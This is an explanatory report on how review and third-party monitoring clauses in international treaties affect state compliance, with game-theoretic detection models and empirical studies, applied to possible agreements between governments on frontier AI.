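# Joint review and third-party monitoring in international agreements: effects on compliance and use in agreements on frontier AI

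## What review and monitoring clauses are, and how compliance is measured

About 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in effect when the political scientist Beth Simmons reviewed the research on whether states comply with them, in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010). Most treaties have no strong external enforcement. The dominant view in the field is that parties comply as long as each gains more from continuing the agreement than from breaking it, and that they punish violations by withdrawing their own cooperation. To do that, they have to know who is violating the treaty. Many treaties therefore provide for reports, inspections, meetings or complaints. The question is whether such provisions change how states behave, particularly those that provide for an early joint examination by the parties themselves and those that give an outside body a role in gathering or checking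 information.

Whether review and monitoring improve compliance matters most to rivals who would each limit a technology only if the others did the same. Suppose two governments would rather stop building a weapon than race, but each would rather race than stop alone. Neither can safely sign an agreement to stop unless it expects to notice cheating in time to respond. Koremenos (2016) points out in *(Re)discovering the continent* that fear of a cheating partner can keep states out of agreements that would benefit them all. Governments considering limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face the same problem.

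### The two clauses and their neighbours

An early joint review clause requires the parties to an agreement to meet by a fixed date soon after it enters into force and examine together how they are carrying it out. They must meet whether or not anyone has a complaint. The simplest clause sets a date, such as twelve months after entry into force, and a subject for the review.

A non-party agency clause gives a role to a body that is not a party to the agreement: an international organisation, another state, a research institute, an NGO or a firm. The role may range from receiving reports to inspecting sites and judging the findings. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance, often through regular inspections of nuclear power facilities. Lawyers and political scientists call it delegation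 when the parties transfer such powers to another body.

Several other arrangements look similar. Under self-reporting, each party supplies information about its own conduct, which the others may have no way to check. Under peer review, other parties examine one state's record and usually write a report with recommendations. As in early joint review, the parties do the work, but they review one state at a time and usually repeat the reviews for as long as the agreement lasts. A review conference gathers all the parties at long intervals to consider the treaty as a whole, including whether to change it. A joint commission is a standing body of the parties' own representatives that discusses alleged violations and unclear points as they come up. Dispute settlement begins with a disagreement between specific parties and, if it succeeds, ends in a ruling or a settlement.

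Real agreements combine these types. The World Trade Organization, for example, regularly examines members' trade policies through its Trade Policy Review Mechanism and also has a judicial process for disputes. It is also sometimes unclear whether a body counts as a non-party agency. A treaty may create its own secretariat with inspectors who answer to the parties collectively but take no instructions from any single party. Such a secretariat is more like the IAEA than like a joint commission of national delegates, even though the treaty creates both the secretariat and the commission.

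### Five design choices

Drafters of a review or monitoring clause have to decide who conducts reviews, when the first review takes place, what access reviewers have, who sees the findings, and what happens after a bad finding.

Barbara Koremenos and the legal scholar Kal Raustiala coded a random sample of treaties and found that the reviewers included parties, treaty bodies, existing international organisations, NGOs, firms and private individuals. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala 2010) describes one of the more unusual examples, in which coffee-importing states required a certificate of origin for each shipment and forwarded the information to the International Coffee Organization. When parties review each other, each wants to catch the others' violations but also to keep some freedom for itself. This conflict may explain why monitoring between states tends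 to look weak compared with a legislature's oversight of its own agencies.

Koremenos and Raustiala borrow the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" from the study of the US Congress to describe when monitoring happens. In a police patrol, someone searches for violations on a regular schedule, while a fire alarm starts only when an aggrieved party or a private actor complains. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a fire-alarm clause, which gives each state party "the right to request an on-site inspection" on the territory of any other. An early joint review is a type of police patrol because it is scheduled in advance. Fire alarms take little effort to run, because the people who already hold the information bring it forward themselves. Raustiala argues that patrols probably deter best where a violator can hide the evidence afterwards. How early to hold the first patrol is a matter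 of judgement, because there may be little to examine after six months, but the parties may have settled into bad habits if it waits five years.

The access reviewers need depends on what they are trying to find out. Anyone with instruments can detect an above-ground nuclear test, so states can rely on their own satellites and seismographs. A hidden trade barrier is obvious to the importing firm that runs into it but to few others, which favours relying on complaints. Almost nobody would come across a secret chemical weapons plant in ordinary business, so finding one probably takes specialised inspectors with a right of entry. That right can expire, as it did when verification arrangements between the United States and Russia lapsed on 5 December 2009. For the first time in fifteen years, American officials could not inspect Russian long-range nuclear bases, which caused alarm in Washington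 (Koremenos 2016, *Monitoring provisions*).

Findings may stay among the parties or be made public. Under the environmental side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement, individuals and NGOs could bring claims to a multilateral body, which could publish a report on them. Publication lets voters, journalists and investors respond to the findings. It also gives the inspected state a reason to reveal less to reviewers, especially where they would see military or commercial secrets.

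The consequences of a bad finding range from a place on a public blacklist to authorised trade sanctions, and can vary independently of everything above. According to Koremenos, almost half of economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, but the share is much lower for security and environmental agreements. Security is also the field where on-site inspection is most common, so it seems that most states that let inspectors into their military sites have not agreed in writing what happens if the inspectors find a violation.

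### How common monitoring clauses are

Koremenos and Raustiala randomly selected 235 agreements within four fields from the United Nations Treaty Series and had at least two trained coders read each one. Of the 235 agreements, 134 (57%) set up some system for monitoring compliance.

| Field | Agreements | With monitoring | Existing international organisation monitors (share of all agreements) | Monitoring only after a complaint (share of agreements with monitoring) | On-site inspection (share of agreements that provide for data collection) |
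|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 60 | 6% | 63% | 0% |
| Environment | 43 | 21 | 19% | 5% | 41% |
| Human rights | 42 | 24 | 36% | 12% | 16% |
| Security | 47 | 29 | 21% | 14% | 83% |

The data usually come from self-reporting. Among agreements that provide for data collection, the parties report on themselves in 91% of the economic ones, 76% of the environmental ones, 67% of the security ones and 42% of those on human rights. Three quarters of the self-reporting agreements in economics and in human rights name no verifier. Non-governmental organisations have a formal monitoring role in 10% of human rights agreements and in none in the other three areas.

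In her later book, Koremenos puts the overall share at 60%, with 89% for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary ones. The disarmament figure is based on few agreements (eight of nine in the 2010 data). She also reports that 63% of human rights agreements delegate monitoring to an existing international organisation. This is consistent with the 36% in the table only if the 63% is a share of the human rights agreements that include monitoring.

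None of these figures is a count of early joint review clauses. The coding separates regular monitoring from monitoring triggered by complaints, but it does not record how soon the first review is due. It also counts bodies created by the treaty as a form of delegation, so it cannot cleanly separate inspectors with some independence from committees of delegates. Treaty texts also understate how much review takes place. In earlier work on environmental agreements, Raustiala, David Victor and Eugene Skolnikoff found that much review happens outside the formal legal structure. For example, the commission for the Baltic Sea reviewed how states were carrying out commitments made under a different organisation.

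In a statistical model that Koremenos and Raustiala label very preliminary, the predicted probability that an agreement has a monitoring system rises from 44% to 92% where states cannot easily tell whether their partners are cooperating. For monitoring by someone other than the member states, the probability rises from 33% to 71%, but only where there is also another obstacle to cooperation, such as an incentive to cheat. The first model predicts only modestly well. It classifies 60% to 67% of agreements correctly, depending on the cut-off, compared with 57% for guessing that every agreement is monitored. The direction is still plausible, and it means that treaties with monitoring tend to govern harder problems than treaties without it. This is one source of the selection effect, a false appearance of causation that arises because states choose their own clauses.

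### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change that the agreement causes, compared with what would have happened without it. An agreement can have full compliance and no effect. For example, if a treaty caps each of three states at 100 missiles, and each has 80 but would have had 80 without the treaty, all three comply but the treaty has changed nothing about how many missiles they hold.

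| State | Missiles it would have built without the treaty | Missiles it built | Complied? | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | Yes | None |
| B | 200 | 120 | No | 80 fewer |
| C | 130 | 100 | Yes | 30 fewer |

Two of the three states complied with the treaty. It prevented 110 missiles, 80 of which are accounted for by state B, the one state that violated it. If the cap had been 250, all three states would have complied, but the treaty would not have prevented any missiles.

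States often negotiate agreements that commit them to roughly what they would have done anyway. Political scientists call these agreements shallow, and states rarely violate them. A high compliance rate is weak evidence that a review clause has worked, because the agreement may have required little of the states that signed it.

Effectiveness is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty (the second column of the table). Researchers have to estimate it from other states or other periods, and Simmons describes the drawbacks of each approach. One common design compares states that ratified a treaty with states that did not, which understates the treaty's effect if non-ratifiers adopt the same norms. Another compares only the parties to find out why some comply more than others. It can show whether a particular pressure works, but not what the treaty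 changed relative to the states outside it.

Measuring compliance requires deciding what to count. A convention on compensation for workplace accidents, one of the agreements in the 2010 sample, requires states to treat foreign workers as they treat their own nationals. Other governments can easily see whether a state has put equal treatment into its law, but it is much harder to tell whether officials enforce that law. A study that looks only at statutes could find full compliance in a country where injured foreign workers receive nothing. An obligation that uses "must" also gives a reviewer something to test, while "should" or imprecise wording leaves a good deal of room for argument.

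### Why closer monitoring can make conduct look worse

Most measures of compliance count only the violations that someone detects. Suppose a state commits 100 violations a year and outside observers detect a fifth of them, so 20 are recorded. The state then admits inspectors and its violations fall to 60, but the inspectors detect half of them, so 30 are recorded. A researcher who had only the record would see a 50% rise in violations and conclude that inspection had made compliance worse, when violations had actually fallen by 40%.

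A similar problem arose in human rights research, where scholars commonly score countries using the annual reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. In studies using such scores, countries that ratified United Nations human rights treaties, such as the Convention Against Torture, appeared more likely over time to abuse human rights than countries that did not. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) attributes this finding to changes over time in what monitoring agencies expect of states, which mean that scores taken directly from their reports conceal real improvements. When Fariss used data that account for systematic changes in the reports, ratification was instead associated with greater respect for human rights. This result held across a variety of measures and statistical models.

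This is an association and may not be causal, because states that already meant to behave better may have been more willing to ratify. Scholars also still disagree about the true trend in repression. But the reversal is a serious warning for anyone studying review clauses, because a clause that works as intended changes the quality of the records researchers later use to judge it.

Observers' standards can shift, and the parties they observe can also respond by hiding more of what they do. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a regime that decides whether to repress activists and whether to conceal it. When concealment becomes easier, the regime moves from open to hidden repression and has more reason to repress overall, so observed repression can fall while total repression rises. Better detection makes concealment harder, so it can increase recorded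 repression while reducing the actual amount. In data from Brazil's National Truth Commission on the military regime, revealed and concealed repression were negatively correlated, which fits the model.

Titova and colleagues' estimates for Russia from 2020 to 2025 give an idea of how large the gap between revealed and total repression might be. Revealed repression rose over the period, much as it did in the established indices. Estimated total repression stayed close to its maximum throughout, so the lower revealed repression in the early years may reflect better concealment. The estimate of total repression depends on the model and on opinion surveys in an authoritarian country, and they present it as a proof of concept. Direct evidence of hidden conduct often comes much later, if at all. The extent of forced disappearances in Guatemala in the 1980s became clear only through a UN-backed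 commission and police files that a human rights organisation discovered after the war.

The number of violations recorded under a monitoring clause can rise because conduct worsened, detection improved or the standard became stricter, and it can fall because conduct improved or violations were better hidden. A researcher studying these clauses therefore needs evidence on how detection changed, or a measure of conduct that does not depend on the monitor. Governments face the same problem when they attach consequences to the record. The US Millennium Challenge Corporation, a government aid agency, uses Freedom House scores in deciding which countries are eligible for assistance. Titova and colleagues warn that policies based on observed repression can reward regimes that have increased total repression and penalise those that have reduced it. A treaty that tied penalties to the raw number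 of detected violations would run the same risk, and the party most open to inspection could face the largest penalties.

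## Theory: why review and outside monitoring might change what states do

A government considering breaking a treaty weighs the immediate gain against the risk of losing its partners' cooperation later. Monitoring increases that risk. Whether the increase is enough to deter a violation depends on the size of the gain, how soon the partners find out, and how often they accuse states that have complied. A simple repeated game shows how these factors interact.

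### A model of detection

Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon. Each receives a benefit b in every period when both comply. A state that cheats receives b plus an extra gain g. The other state detects the cheating with probability p, and if it does, cooperation ends permanently and neither receives anything more. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives next period. If a period is a year and d is 0.9, a state values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's.

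A state that always complies receives b + db + d²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1−d). At d = 0.9 this is 10b. If the state cheats once, it gains g immediately, but with probability p it loses everything it would have received from the next period on, which is worth db/(1−d). Compliance pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ p × db/(1−d), which is the same as g/b ≤ dp/(1−d).

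The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the agreement can withstand, measured in periods of cooperation. With d = 0.9, the limit is 0.9 if p is 0.1 and 4.5 if p is 0.5. An agreement whose parties could each gain 2b by cheating would hold only under the stronger monitoring. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every period until its partner catches it. But monitoring does little to restrain a government that cares mostly about the present. If d is 0.5, even certain detection gives a limit of only 1.

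Monitors also make mistakes. Let q be the probability that, in a given period, a monitor wrongly finds a complying state in violation and cooperation ends. This false-alarm rate weakens the agreement in two ways. Compliance is worth less, because the benefits may stop at any time through no fault of the state: their total value falls from b/(1−d) to b/(1−d+dq). Cheating also adds less to the risk of punishment, because a state that complies already runs the risk q. The limit becomes

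g/b ≤ d(p−q)/(1−d+dq).

At p = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 lowers the limit from 4.5 to about 1.9 if only one state can be falsely accused, and to about 1.2 if its partner runs the same risk.

### What an outside agency or an early review could add

The table gives the limit for several monitoring systems, with d = 0.9 and errors about one state only.

| Monitoring system | Detection (p) | False alarms (q) | Largest g/b at which compliance pays |
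|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, no errors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Better detection, no errors | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Better detection, some errors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Same detection, few errors | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Very good detection, some errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| More detection, more errors | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

An outside agency could raise p by employing specialists and by entering places that a rival's officials may not enter. It could also lower q, because its inspectors can look at a suspicious site before anyone makes an accusation and have less to gain than a rival from finding a violation. If a system catches half of all cheating and wrongly accuses a complying state 10% of the time, cutting false alarms (q) to 2% is worth almost as much as raising detection (p) to 90%. Simply lowering the standard of proof can lead to a weaker agreement even though it catches more cheating,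 as the last row of the table shows.

An early joint review is more likely to reduce false alarms than to uncover a hidden programme. Some early suspicions will come from different readings of the text or from incomplete declarations, and a scheduled meeting lets a government ask about them without accusing anybody. If the discussion clears half of the states that would otherwise have faced a false finding, then with p at 0.5, q falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the limit rises from 1.9 to 2.8. But a cheater can use the same meeting to explain away suspicions. If half of the guilty states also clear themselves, p drops to 0.25 and the limit falls to 1.2, which is worse than having no meeting. Joint review therefore helps only if honest parties can clear themselves more easily than dishonest ones, and for that they probably need to bring evidence that the others can check.

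The timing of reviews also matters. Suppose the parties can detect cheating only at reviews held every k periods, and each review catches a cheater with probability p however long the cheating has lasted. A cheater then collects g in each of the k periods before it risks being caught, and the limit becomes p·dᵏ/(1−dᵏ). With p at 0.5, the limit is 4.5 for annual reviews but only 0.7 for reviews every five years. An early first review shortens only the first interval. If the second review comes five years later, a state that passed the first has as much reason to cheat as it would under a five-year schedule from the start.

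In the model, a cheater loses only the benefits of this one agreement. Simmons describes reputation as a second source of loss, since governments that learn of a violation may become less willing to make other agreements with the violator. That would raise the limit, but it is unreliable because reputation carries over poorly between unrelated fields and works badly where conduct is hard to observe. A government may also want different reputations with different audiences. In trade, for example, it may want voters to see it as responsive to local industry while it tries to persuade foreign governments that it is cooperative.

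### When cheating brings a decisive gain

The model also assumes that a cheater still needs the agreement after it has cheated. This assumption fails if secret work could give a state such an advantage that it no longer needed its rival's cooperation, because ending the agreement would then not harm it. The relevant probability is then the chance that the rival detects the work before it is finished, which is 1−(1−p)ᵀ if the work takes T periods.

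If the chance of detection in each period, p, is 0.1, the chance of detecting a project before it ends is 65% when it lasts ten periods and 27% when it lasts three. Raising p to 0.5 increases the three-period figure to 88%. Faster technology can cancel out better inspection. If p doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 but the project shortens from ten periods to four, the chance of detection falls from 65% to 59%.

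Even a high chance of detection may not deter the attempt if the prize is large enough. Suppose a state receives its usual b in each period of a three-period project, loses everything if its rival detects the work, and otherwise ends up with an advantage worth G in total. With d = 0.9, cheating beats permanent compliance if G is more than about 14b at p = 0.1, or about 92b at p = 0.5. Better detection greatly raises the prize needed to make cheating worthwhile, but a government that believes the prize is almost unlimited may try anyway.

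Detection must also come early enough to allow a response. In 1977 the US Congress required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. *On Compliance*, an article on why states keep or break treaties, explains that Carter administration officials took this to mean that the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively (Chayes and Chayes 1993). If a response takes one period, detection in the final period of a three-period project comes too late. With a 50% chance of detection in each period, the probability of detection in time then falls from 88% to 75%.

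The formula treats each period as an independent chance to find the work. That is probably too optimistic, because inspectors who miss a well-hidden site this year are likely to miss it next year for the same reasons. According to Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, South Africa essentially kept twenty years of nuclear activity out of public view. If the chance of exposure had been an independent 10% each year, the probability of exposure over those twenty years would have been 88%. One case cannot refute the assumption of independence, but it suggests that several years of clean inspections provide less reassurance than the formula implies.

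### Management or enforcement

So far this section has treated every violation as a deliberate choice. Chayes and Chayes believe that such violations are rare. In their view, nobody can establish empirically whether states generally tend to comply with treaties or do so only when it suits them, so the choice between these assumptions should depend on which helps people design better treaties. They assume that states tend to comply, and they give three reasons. Officials have limited time and usually follow an established rule instead of weighing its advantages and drawbacks again. States also spend years negotiating treaties to fit their interests, and most governments feel some obligation to obey the law.

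If that is right, something other than calculation must explain most departures from treaty rules. Chayes and Chayes give three explanations.

Treaty language is often ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed. The United States did not react, and some observers thought that this encouraged the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American conduct was also open to dispute. US crews put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although the parties had promised in a separate missile agreement not to conceal weapons from each other's satellites. The governments settled the shelter dispute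 with an explicit rule in a later treaty. These episodes are a good argument for discussing doubtful conduct early, before a government has built something large based on its own reading of the text.

Some states cannot do what they promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their annual consumption of the main chemicals. An expert group set up by the parties found that most of the countries that had fallen short were developing countries without the knowledge and technical expertise to produce the data, so threats would have achieved little. Although such a violation is real, ending cooperation over it does the same damage in the model as ending it over a false alarm, because both sides lose their future benefits and no one is deterred.

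Compliance also takes time. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to make their cuts. After twelve months, reviewers could have checked plans, declarations and the first steps, but they would have learned little from a simple count of weapons about whether either side meant to finish.

This diagnosis suggests managing compliance through clearer rules, discussion of disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. The approach tolerates some violations. Chayes and Chayes compare a treaty to a speed limit that most drivers exceed by about ten miles an hour while the police look on. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious breach of the ABM Treaty, but the treaty remained in force throughout the dispute, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The model's assumption that detection ends cooperation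 is therefore too harsh. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms control to a settlement, which is a kind of penalty, so it is hard to know whether discussion alone would have been enough.

The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that states usually comply with treaties and that violations are rarely punished, but they attribute this to most treaties being shallow. They argue that treaties with more depth, meaning those that require more change from states, need stronger enforcement.

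Their tariff game shows why. Two states start with tariffs of 100% and can agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each gains if both comply, but the gain from cheating rises faster. If one state cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can deter it only for cuts of up to about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed utilities, but in the detection model too, deeper commitments raise g/b and therefore need better monitoring or a heavier loss after detection.

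Downs and colleagues support the argument with treaties that states complied with but that required little change from them. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing numbers and let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. But when trade rules became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. The new World Trade Organization ended states' power under the old system to block rulings against themselves.

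They also cite violations that confusion or incapacity cannot explain. After the First World War, the Washington Naval Treaty limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American ships were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. According to one historian they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about or suspected. In fisheries agreements, too, the main violators were often rich states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

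These cases refute the claim that deliberate cheating hardly matters, but they do not show how common it is, because Downs and colleagues chose them as counterexamples and say they are not typical. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War also fit their argument poorly. START cut warheads by 40% and nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30% without provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what the two sides would have built without the treaty. That may well be true, but if a treaty's depth is measured against a baseline that nobody can observe, a defender of either school can reinterpret an inconvenient treaty as shallower or deeper than it looks. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

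The two accounts are hard to separate in the case of oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that they would not need to wash oily water into the sea, and almost all of them did. Anyone who boards a ship can see whether it has the tanks, so violations became far easier to detect. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and punishment increased together, so we cannot tell from this case how well either would have worked alone.

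Both schools want more transparency, so an early joint review could help under either theory. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a review that leads to clarification and practical help should improve conduct even without penalties. If Downs and colleagues are right, it should do so where the temptation to cheat is small, but in more demanding agreements only if the other parties respond to what they learn. The second view seems safer to plan for when rivals would each gain a lot by cheating, but it is no reason not to try clarification and practical help first.

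### The selection effect

The same dispute makes these theories hard to test with data. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. Her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so high compliance may reflect easy commitments.

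Governments also choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments would keep their currencies free of restrictions with or without a treaty. Fifty governments join a treaty that requires this, including 45 of those 60. Then 45 of the 50 members (90%) keep their currencies unrestricted, compared with 15 of the 50 non-members (30%). The treaty caused none of this gap of 60 percentage points.

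Von Stein (2005) made this problem central to the field in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* She reexamined earlier research on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement, under which members commit themselves to avoid restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. States that had accepted the commitment generally kept it, but either the commitment itself or the conditions that led them to accept it could explain why. A treaty constrains if it changes what its members do, and screens if it only separates states that would have complied anyway from those that would not. Von Stein argued that researchers have to account for every source of selection. They can adjust for differences they can measure, such as income or trade, but no data set directly records a government's private intentions.

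Beth Simmons, who had done the earlier research, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection bias was a real problem. But a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not show that the treaty had no effect. They also objected that von Stein's statistical method relied on strong assumptions about how the data were distributed, and they attributed little of the difference between the two sets of results to selection bias. The exchange did not settle the question, because correcting for unobserved motives requires assumptions, and the result can change with them.

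Intrusive monitoring could both screen governments before they join an agreement and constrain them afterward. Simmons distinguishes the burdens of entering an agreement from the consequences of violating one. A government that meant to cheat would be less willing to accept the burdens of entry, and the consequences of violation constrain governments that have joined. Agreeing to admit inspectors may therefore reveal good intentions, and the inspectors may then make it harder for a later government to change course. A simple comparison of treaties with and without inspection would mix these two effects.

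Statistical comparisons across treaties also have to account for selection, which can bias estimates of the effects of review and monitoring clauses in either direction. Cooperative states may be more willing to accept strict review, which would make review look more useful than it is. But Koremenos and Raustiala's data suggest that governments tend to add monitoring where cheating is attractive and hard to see, which would make monitoring look less useful.

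### When states leave monitoring to the victims

Governments do not set up an inspectorate every time better detection would help. According to Dai, their choice depends on whether they want to protect the people or states that a violation harms, and whether those victims can easily tell that someone has broken the rules and who it was. The four possible combinations lead to four kinds of monitoring.

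| | Victims can easily detect violations | Victims cannot easily detect violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims detect violations and their governments bring complaints (world trade) | A treaty organisation or similar body detects and reports violations (IMF, nuclear non-proliferation) |
| **Governments do not want to protect the victims** | Victims detect violations and NGOs publicise them (human rights) | NGOs do most of the work (many environmental agreements) |

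An exporter hurt by an illegal trade barrier has a strong incentive to tell its government, so states can avoid paying for inspectors. Dai finds that the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of national trade policy do little in practice to uncover violations and may never have been meant to, which fits this account. Relying on exporters can leave violations unaddressed, because a firm that documents one pays for the work while its competitors share the benefit, and its government may have other priorities.

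When a state builds weapons in secret, the potential victims are other states, which may notice nothing until a test. They therefore have a reason to pay for inspectors, and some may care enough to bear most of the cost themselves, which helps overcome the temptation to let others pay. Under human rights agreements, victims know what has happened to them, but the violator is usually their own government, and speaking out may bring more abuse. States have given human rights treaty bodies little authority and rely mainly on self-reporting. In a 1992 UN survey of 164 parties to the main conventions, nearly all were late with at least one report.

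Dai's theory implies that copying a successful monitoring system into another field can fail. An environmental agreement with nuclear-style inspectors may look strong, but governments that also want to shelter their own industries have little reason to fund them. Dai's cases are brief illustrations chosen for breadth. The theory explains which arrangement states are likely to adopt, but it does not show that the arrangement catches most violations.

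The choice between joint review and an outside monitor also depends on the number of parties. Dai notes that where victims cannot detect violations, states can either monitor each other or pay a common body to do it, and that using a common body becomes more efficient as membership grows. If every state inspects every other, two parties need two sets of inspections and ten parties need ninety. A common body could inspect all ten parties with ten sets. Joint review therefore suits two or three rivals, and an agency becomes more attractive as others join, though rivals who strongly distrust each other's inspectors may want an agency from the beginning.

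Outside monitors can also influence governments by publishing their findings. According to Simmons's summary of Dai's later work, treaty bodies with no power to punish can still tell voters how their own government has behaved. This works if many voters want compliance and the information is new to them. A confidential report to other governments would not reach those voters, and even a public one may have little effect in a country without competitive elections.

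### Monitoring that reveals too much

Even a state that intends to comply and wants to prove it may refuse inspection because of what else the inspectors would see. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that monitoring can reveal too much for states to accept it. For example, an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, and a rival could use that knowledge in an attack.

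The detection model can include this loss of security. Let c be the security a state loses in each period because of inspection, so that the agreement is worth b−c to it. The largest gain from cheating that the agreement can deter is then dp(1−c/b)/(1−d), measured in units of b as before. Suppose that each ten-percentage-point increase in p reduces the state's security by 15% of b. The limit is about 0.8 at p = 0.1 and rises to 1.5 at p = 1/3. It then falls to 1.1 at p = 0.5, because the state has little to lose if the agreement ends. At p = 0.67 the agreement is worth nothing. If cheating would bring a gain of 2b, no amount of inspection makes compliance worthwhile, although inspection at p = 0.5 would easily do so if it involved no loss of security.

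This problem could prevent an agreement between two governments even if both prefer one to a race and neither plans to cheat. It also makes refusing inspectors weaker evidence of guilt, because the state may be hiding either an illegal programme or a legal secret, and its rival may be unable to tell which.

Chayes and Chayes report two episodes that fit the trade-off. The United States had insisted for years on extensive on-site inspection in arms control, but drew back when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspection in 1987. It did the same in negotiations on chemical weapons. Chayes and Chayes do not give the reason, so other concerns may have contributed. The second episode concerns American research on missile defence in space. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against internal rules and concluded that the equipment complied with the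 ABM Treaty, often because of power limits or other design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The United States would probably have rejected the same assurance from the Soviet Union. To prove its own compliance, the United States would have had to disclose details of the design.

An outside agency might reduce the cost of inspection (c in the model) without lowering p, by examining sensitive material and passing on only its conclusion. The IMF has long done something similar with economic information. Its staff study a member's finances in detail and discuss them with the Fund's directors, and Dai notes that the information usually stays out of public view. For this to work in inspections, the inspected state has to trust the agency not to leak, and the other parties have to accept a finding without seeing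 the evidence. Rivals may find both hard, especially if they suspect that some of the agency's staff also report to a government.

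## Statistical comparisons across treaties between states

Agreements that provide for review and outside monitoring should do better than otherwise similar agreements if these measures deter cheating or clear up misunderstandings. Researchers have looked for this difference in two sets of treaties, one covering almost every subject on which governments make treaties and the other covering only agreements between European rivals about conventional weapons.

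### Results pooled from 82 studies

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They pooled the 82 higher-quality studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

The project began in public health. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), defined those determinants broadly enough to include armed conflict, human rights, poverty, trade and water supply, so the review covered treaties on most subjects. The researchers did not expect to find randomised trials, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. Most of the 90 treaty studies in an earlier review had followed many countries over many years. The pooled results therefore include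 any selection effects that remained in the original studies. Simmons calls the available methods for removing these effects "highly imperfect".

The review measures treaties' effectiveness rather than states' compliance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Studies associated a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, with two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including more child labour.

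The review also sorted accountability provisions into four types: complaint, enforcement, oversight and transparency mechanisms. It compared them only among treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, tended to have better results. The other three types showed no association with effectiveness. An early joint review or an outside inspectorate would presumably count as oversight, and a duty to publish reports as transparency. This evidence suggests that neither of the clauses examined here would help much unless a penalty came with it.

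That is the least favorable statistical result for review clauses, and it fits the claim by Downs and colleagues that agreements with demanding terms need enforcement. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons.

### What the pooled results can hide

An average across a broad category of treaties can hide the effect of a strong clause. Suppose ten treaties have oversight mechanisms. In two of them, inspectors with a right of entry cut violations by 40%. In the other eight, a committee reads late and incomplete self-reports, and nothing changes. The average reduction is 8%, which a researcher could easily fail to distinguish from zero. That average would be a fair summary of oversight as governments usually practise it, but a poor guide for a government deciding whether to admit inspectors. Hoffman and colleagues planned from the start to pool broadly across populations,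 treaties and outcomes and then look for reasons why results differed, but with 53 treaties they could not examine many reasons at once.

In the 2016 plan, enforcement included naming and shaming as well as material penalties. If the final coding kept naming and shaming in that category, some of the apparent benefit of enforcement could come from publicity, which outside monitors often provide. The summary for policymakers mentions only sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement.

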